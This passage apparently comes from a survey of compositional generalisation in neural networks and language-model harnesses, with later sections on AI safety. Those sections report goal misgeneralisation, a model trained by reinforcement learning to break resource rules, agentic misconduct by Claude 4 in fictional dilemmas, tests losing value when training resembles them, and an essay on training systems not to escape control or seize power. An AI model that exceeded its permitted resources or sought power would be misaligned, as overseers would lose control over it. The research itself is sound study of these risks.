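The disagreement about new abilities partly reflects differences between the tasks. The string model wrote out its reasoning, so it could learn a procedure and apply it to more functions, whereas the benchmark models learned to give the answer directly. The benchmark models had also already trained on the commands used for reinforcement learning, which probably left few failures to learn from. They still had room to improve, since even ten attempts solved only 24 per cent of the SCAN length test.

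### Composition outside the network

A program around the model, called a harness, can also do some of the composing. It supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. In many harnesses, the model receives the full record of its work at every step, so a long task also gives it a long and unfamiliar input.

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) proposes splitting an unfamiliar task into model calls that are each "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model can reliably handle each input, whether or not it trained on that exact kind of input.

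The main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that stores the task's text in a Python session. The root model writes code to inspect the text, split it and send the pieces to other calls of the same model. To count the questions about places in a very long list, for example, the root can send out batches of questions to be labelled and then count the labels in Python. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call can look the same as before.

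Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones. "Code only" means the model could write Python but not make further calls. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | Increase in length | Model alone, trained | Code only, trained | RLM, untrained | RLM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (finding passages) | 64 times | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
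| GraphWalks (following links) | 2 to 8 times | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed questions) | 8 times | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| OOLONG (labelling and counting) | 8 times | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (matching items) | 4 times | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (choosing the best answer) | 16 times | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Ordinary code was enough for much of the first two tasks. The OOLONG tasks require judging what each item means, and there the extra model calls made a large difference. The tests had only 20 to 115 examples each, so small differences in the table mean little.

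The root's training did not transfer equally well to all tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 30.5 alone and 46.1 in the RLM harness. Training on the six short tasks raised the harness average only to 48.5. Without training, the weaker Qwen3-30B scored lower in the harness (15.3) than alone (22.6), so a model also has to be able to use the harness effectively.

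Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the root on artificial tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a suitable strategy and built new tasks that required it. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced real calls. Supervised training on about 9,500 solutions raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 46.1 to 58.5 and cut its average number of turns from 18.4 to 6.5. This shows that a strategy learned on artificial tasks can work on real ones, but Qwen did not have to discover the strategies itself.

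The researchers then joined four tasks into a sequence in which solving each task revealed the next. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5 per cent of the time when given separately. It completed 55.2 per cent of the sequences. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2 per cent, but training the model on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5 per cent. If the model had made errors independently and at the same rate as on separate tasks, it would have completed about 90 per cent of the sequences, so joining the tasks still made them harder.

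### A controller with ready-made modules

The RLM divides its work much as the compositional recursive learner does, with the root call as the controller and the other calls as modules. The main difference is how much each system has learned before this training begins.

| Part | Compositional recursive learner | RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | learned from random weights | pretrained model with further training |
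| Modules | small networks learned with the controller | calls to the pretrained model, and Python operations |
| Execution | hand-written evaluator | hand-written harness and Python session |
| Input to each module | limits set by the designers | chosen by the root's code |
| Other help | curriculum and chosen types of module | written instructions on how to use the harness |

Pretraining largely removes the chicken-and-egg problem that Chang and colleagues faced, because the RLM's modules already work when the controller starts to learn. In the reinforcement learning experiments, only the root's tokens counted towards the training objective, but the modules still changed somewhat because the root and the other calls share weights.

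Unlike the compositional recursive learner, the RLM keeps the original text, so the root can return to it after a mistake. The root can also write programs with branches.

People still supplied much of the RLM's method. They instructed the root to inspect the text first, plan how to divide the task, and send about 20 pieces at a time, each up to about 100,000 characters long. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detailed advice on planning and delegation, the results followed roughly the same pattern on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, MRCRv2, the model learned a solution that worked on short texts but did not generalise to long ones.

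## When behaviour outside the training distribution can be predicted

When the Recursive Language Model splits an unfamiliar task into familiar model calls, it relies on an argument that applies to any system that composes transformations. We can predict the system's answer to a new combination if three things are true:

- Each module gives the right output for every input it will receive.
- The controller chooses the right modules in the right order and stops at the right time.
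- The modules affect each other only through their outputs.

The first module then turns the input into a correct intermediate result, the next module turns that into another correct result, and so on to the end. Testing "add 3", "double" and "negate" on all ten digits takes 30 tests. If the controller is reliable and the modules do not interfere with each other, those 30 tests are enough to predict the answer to every sequence, however long.

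### How the premises fail

Continuous values can drift outside the range a module was trained on, whereas digits can't, because every operation on a digit gives another digit. Suppose one network has learned to add 3 and another to square, both from numbers between −3 and 3. In "add 3, then square", a starting value of 2 becomes 5, which is outside the squaring network's training range. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network of ReLU units continues in a straight line beyond its training data, so a good fit to x² up to 3 continues roughly as 6x − 9. It turns 5 into about 21 instead of 25, and 10 into about 51 instead of 100. Testing each network on numbers between −3 and 3 would not reveal these errors.

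A module can also be wrong on familiar inputs if nobody checks its output. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The system may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, because stopping is correct in both cases. The mistake matters if engineers reuse the detectors in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

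Correct modules are of little use if the controller chooses badly. In the compositional recursive learner's unsuccessful run on 20 terms, the controller subtracted before multiplying and tried to halt too early. Language models make poor choices too. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models a prompt with examples of simple tasks and asked them to combine the skills. The simple examples sometimes lowered accuracy, because the models had trouble matching skills to steps.

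The parts of a task can also affect each other without exchanging any outputs. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. No answer depended on another, so one mistake could not cause another. Accuracy still fell by more than the models' error rates on separate questions would predict. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points, and some smaller models lost far more.

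The models had spent less reasoning on each question. In open models, the amount of reasoning per question fell roughly in proportion to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions and the exponent is the median across models and datasets. With ten questions, each gets about 29 per cent of its usual reasoning. The models still answered questions correctly when these normally needed only a little reasoning, but often failed on those that needed a lot.

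The failures were still fairly predictable. Each model failed on much the same questions at different prompt sizes, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between models was only 0.24. A developer could therefore predict which questions a model would get wrong, but only after testing that model on some combinations.

The argument fails for a new primitive, because no module is right for it. Rocha and colleagues describe a network that stores a fitted vector for every person in a family tree. It can learn who is whose grandparent within the tree, but it has no useful vector for someone from another family. A program that applies the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" works for anyone once it has the facts, and it can report when a fact is missing. The network outputs an answer whether or not it has a useful vector for the person, and may do so with high confidence.

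### The arithmetic of long chains

In practice, modules make occasional mistakes, and these matter more as the chain grows. Suppose there are ten possible answers, each step is right with probability p, and any mistake turns the final answer into a random digit. If mistakes are independent, the accuracy after n steps is about

p^n + (1 − p^n)/10.

The table gives this accuracy as a percentage, including for the 99 reductions in a 100-term expression.

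| Accuracy per step (p) | 10 steps | 99 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.994 | 94.7 | 59.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.999 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 43.1 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.4 |

The compositional recursive learner's accuracy of about 60 per cent on 100 terms therefore implies that p is near 0.994. To reach 99 per cent, p would have to be near 0.9999, which means about one-fiftieth as many mistakes. A short test would not reliably show the difference, because with p at 0.994 the learner would complete 100 separate steps without a mistake more than half the time.

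The formula simplifies what happens after a mistake by giving the final answer a one-in-ten chance of still being correct. Multiplication can remove an earlier error, as multiplying by zero always does. Across all pairings of the nine possible errors with the ten digits, multiplication removes the error in 17 of 90 cases. Addition never removes one, so a single mistake in a long sum always gives a wrong answer. The value of p also varies between learners. By the same formula, the learner trained only on numerals, which was around 80 per cent accurate on 20 terms, got about 98.7 per cent of its steps right.

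A constant error rate is a particularly poor assumption for language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no facts from training. When the models answered without written reasoning, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

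To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history also reduced accuracy somewhat. Earlier errors still affected larger models, but did not affect models trained to reason before answering.

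We can calculate the reliability of a chain without assuming that errors are independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) explains that the probability of getting every step right is the product of each step's probability of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. To predict success on a chain of 50 steps, we therefore need to know the model's accuracy at step 50 after 49 correct steps.

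A system can complete a long chain of steps if it catches mistakes before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system asked for several answers at each step and took a vote. Most steps needed few rounds of voting, though one needed 18. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Another approach, described in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), is to corrupt some of a network's intermediate values during training so that the network learns to detect and repair them.

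### Exactness at inference

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues proposed a stricter condition for predictable behaviour. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the computation behind its answer has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close approximation is not enough, because training established its accuracy only where there were data. The condition applies when the model produces an answer, not during training, so a network may help to search for a formula as long as the formula then produces the answers.

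The best evidence for this view is that the same kind of network can extrapolate one function correctly and fail on another. The absolute value of x consists of two straight lines, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. If the training range includes the corner at zero, the network can continue the function correctly at any distance, but it can't do this for x², which keeps curving. The training data must also show every part of the pattern, so a network that can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth will not produce all fifty after training on three.

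Most AI systems contain some fitted parts, so Rocha and colleagues ask which parts each output depends on. Suppose a network calculates a point's distance from the centre and then applies a fitted function to it. The point's direction can't affect the output, so the network should work in new directions but not necessarily at new distances. In their test, the average error of such networks was 0.046 in new directions and 4.88 at new distances.

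For a chain of n modules, they derive the bound

final error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…L_n + ε₂L₃…L_n + … + ε_n,

where ε is the largest error that a module adds and L is the most that a module can magnify a difference in its input. An exact module adds no error. Suppose each of 20 modules adds at most 0.0001. If each can double a difference, the final error could be as large as 105. If none magnifies differences, it is at most 0.002, and if each halves them, it stays below 0.0002. Approximate modules can therefore form a reliable chain, provided that the later ones do not magnify errors and every input stays in the range where ε holds.

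The condition also affects whether a system can identify which of its predictions are correct. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²), which forms circular waves, using points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4. A program that searched for formulas recovered the exact expression. Because the waves repeat, the training data and this formula determine the values of 56.3 per cent of the test points. On those points, the formula's error was about 10^(−16), while the average error of a group of six networks was 4.43, although the true values lie between −1 and 1.

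Disagreement within a group of networks and distance from the training data, which developers often treat as signs that an answer is unreliable, were misleading in this test. Both were higher on average for the points whose values the training data determined than for the rest. An input can be far from the training data and still have a predictable answer if we know the rule that connects it to that data.

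Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted if, for example, a fitted network exactly matched a curved function on new inputs chosen to make the network fail. The search program had the advantage of including the sine function among its building blocks. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula, but the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the error.

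A larger limitation is that many tasks do not require exact agreement. Redhardt and colleagues' networks were almost perfectly accurate on held-out tasks, and the solution in their proof only approximates multiplication. When a module has ten possible inputs, an experimenter can check them all, and rounding each output to the nearest digit removes small errors before the next step. The criterion is most useful for systems that must work far beyond the range anyone can test. It is hard to apply to ordinary language, where no one knows the exact process that generated the data.

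### Competence without the intended goal

The premises also matter for judging AI systems, because a system may handle an unfamiliar task competently without doing what its developers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained on game levels where a coin is always at the far right may learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent can still avoid every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. The paper suggests that this could be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

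*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows that the problem can arise even when the designers specify the goal correctly. "Reach the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent can't learn from the reward which one is intended. This is another case of underspecification. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it capability misgeneralisation when the system simply becomes incompetent.

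*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that early examples of goal misgeneralisation came from cases where training and test data were very different, so they did not show that it would happen in realistic settings. Goal misgeneralisation was also often hard to distinguish from a loss of abilities, and developers are unlikely to deploy a system that loses its abilities along with its goal.

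### Experiments on trained restraints

More recent experiments test whether an agent's trained restraints carry over to new tasks along with its skills. A restraint, such as a rule against exceeding a spending limit, loosely resembles a module that has to combine with every task, though these experiments do not show that a model stores a restraint as a separate part.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. One agent flew a simulated drone to a target, and the other, a small language model, managed customer records. The figures measure how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's, so lower is better.

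| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Drone | avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone | prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks its error was much larger when it imitated the safe teacher. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than unsafe behaviour does. For example, a drone that ignores forbidden areas can take similar routes to two neighbouring targets, but a drone that avoids those areas may have to go around opposite sides of the same area to reach them.

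A proof for a simple class of control problems supports this explanation. Under certain conditions, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best unsafe one. The proof does not cover every case in that class. The experiments used only imitation and measured distance from the teacher instead of how often the agents acted unsafely.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model of 4 billion weights on tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more than any permitted solution. In one group of tasks, the model could get more work done by using more of a resource than it was allowed. Training that rewarded only the work raised the average work score from 0.68 to 0.91, but the share of attempts that broke the rule rose from 27 to 75 per cent. When the model had permission to use more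 of the resource, the same training produced almost perfect work, so a test under those conditions alone would have shown the improvement but not the rule-breaking.

Shen then added a penalty for any violation. The violation rate fell to 8 per cent, and the model still made good use of extra resources when it had permission. The restraint partly carried over to tasks with different rules that had not appeared in this training. The figures below are the percentages of attempts that the model completed without breaking a rule.

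| New requirement | Trained for work only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about evidence and approval change during the task | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| An approval creates new obligations | 27.1 | 62.5 |

Both versions of the model did all or almost all of the required work, so they differed in restraint rather than competence. The penalty helped less when tasks combined changing rules with limits on permission, raising the share of compliant attempts by 10.9 percentage points. Shen did not test larger models and notes that the effect of model size is unknown.

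### From conversation to action

A model may also behave well in conversation but not when developers connect it to software tools that let it act. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), training has to make good behaviour carry over to new situations and, separately, to tool use. A model's answers about what it would do are therefore weak evidence of what it will do as an agent.

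Anthropic found such a gap in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. They think this is the main reason the model sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas where it could take actions.

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations were less like the test, but training on them worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas, used about one twenty-eighth as much data, and gave better results on a broader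 assessment.

Training on scenarios close to those in a test can therefore make the test less informative. A model may pass because it has learned how to behave in that kind of scenario, and still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misconduct on the test, but not in a separate set of automated checks.

### Whether broader training carries restraints over

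If narrow training causes these failures, broader training might prevent them. The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The resulting model did better than one with the usual training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three.

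Another version of the model was trained with such conversations about health only. It improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. This is better evidence of transfer, because the training and test subjects did not overlap. But the evaluations measure average behaviour, so they do not show that a particular restraint will hold in every new combination.

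Earlier training can also affect how a model generalises from later training. In a May 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that described different values, then trained them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. On unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, each model's preferences followed the values in its documents. The cheese examples fitted several sets of values, and the documents influenced which set each model adopted. In a more realistic test, the same method allowed training on simple conversations to improve behaviour in complex tasks that involved tools.

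The effect of such documents does not always last or extend to other kinds of task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested models trained on fictional accounts of AI systems that behaved well or badly. Models trained on accounts of good behaviour did better on multiple-choice questions close to those accounts. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and was not significant on average in tasks that required actions. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results do not directly conflict.

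*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that training on the reasons for a behaviour helps the behaviour generalise, even in very simple models. But later training on harmless material could erase the behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. A developer who has shown that a restraint carries over to new tasks would therefore have to test it again after further training.

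Whether broader training would also work for the most consequential decisions is still conjecture. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay without experiments, proposes training a system on many versions of choices such as whether to escape human control or take power when it has the chance. It compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, but a fork with two or six differs more from those it has seen. According to the essay, such training could also backfire. If most of a system's training has rewarded the pursuit of power, the effect of a few examples that train it to be a helpful assistant may not last once it reasons about its own goals.
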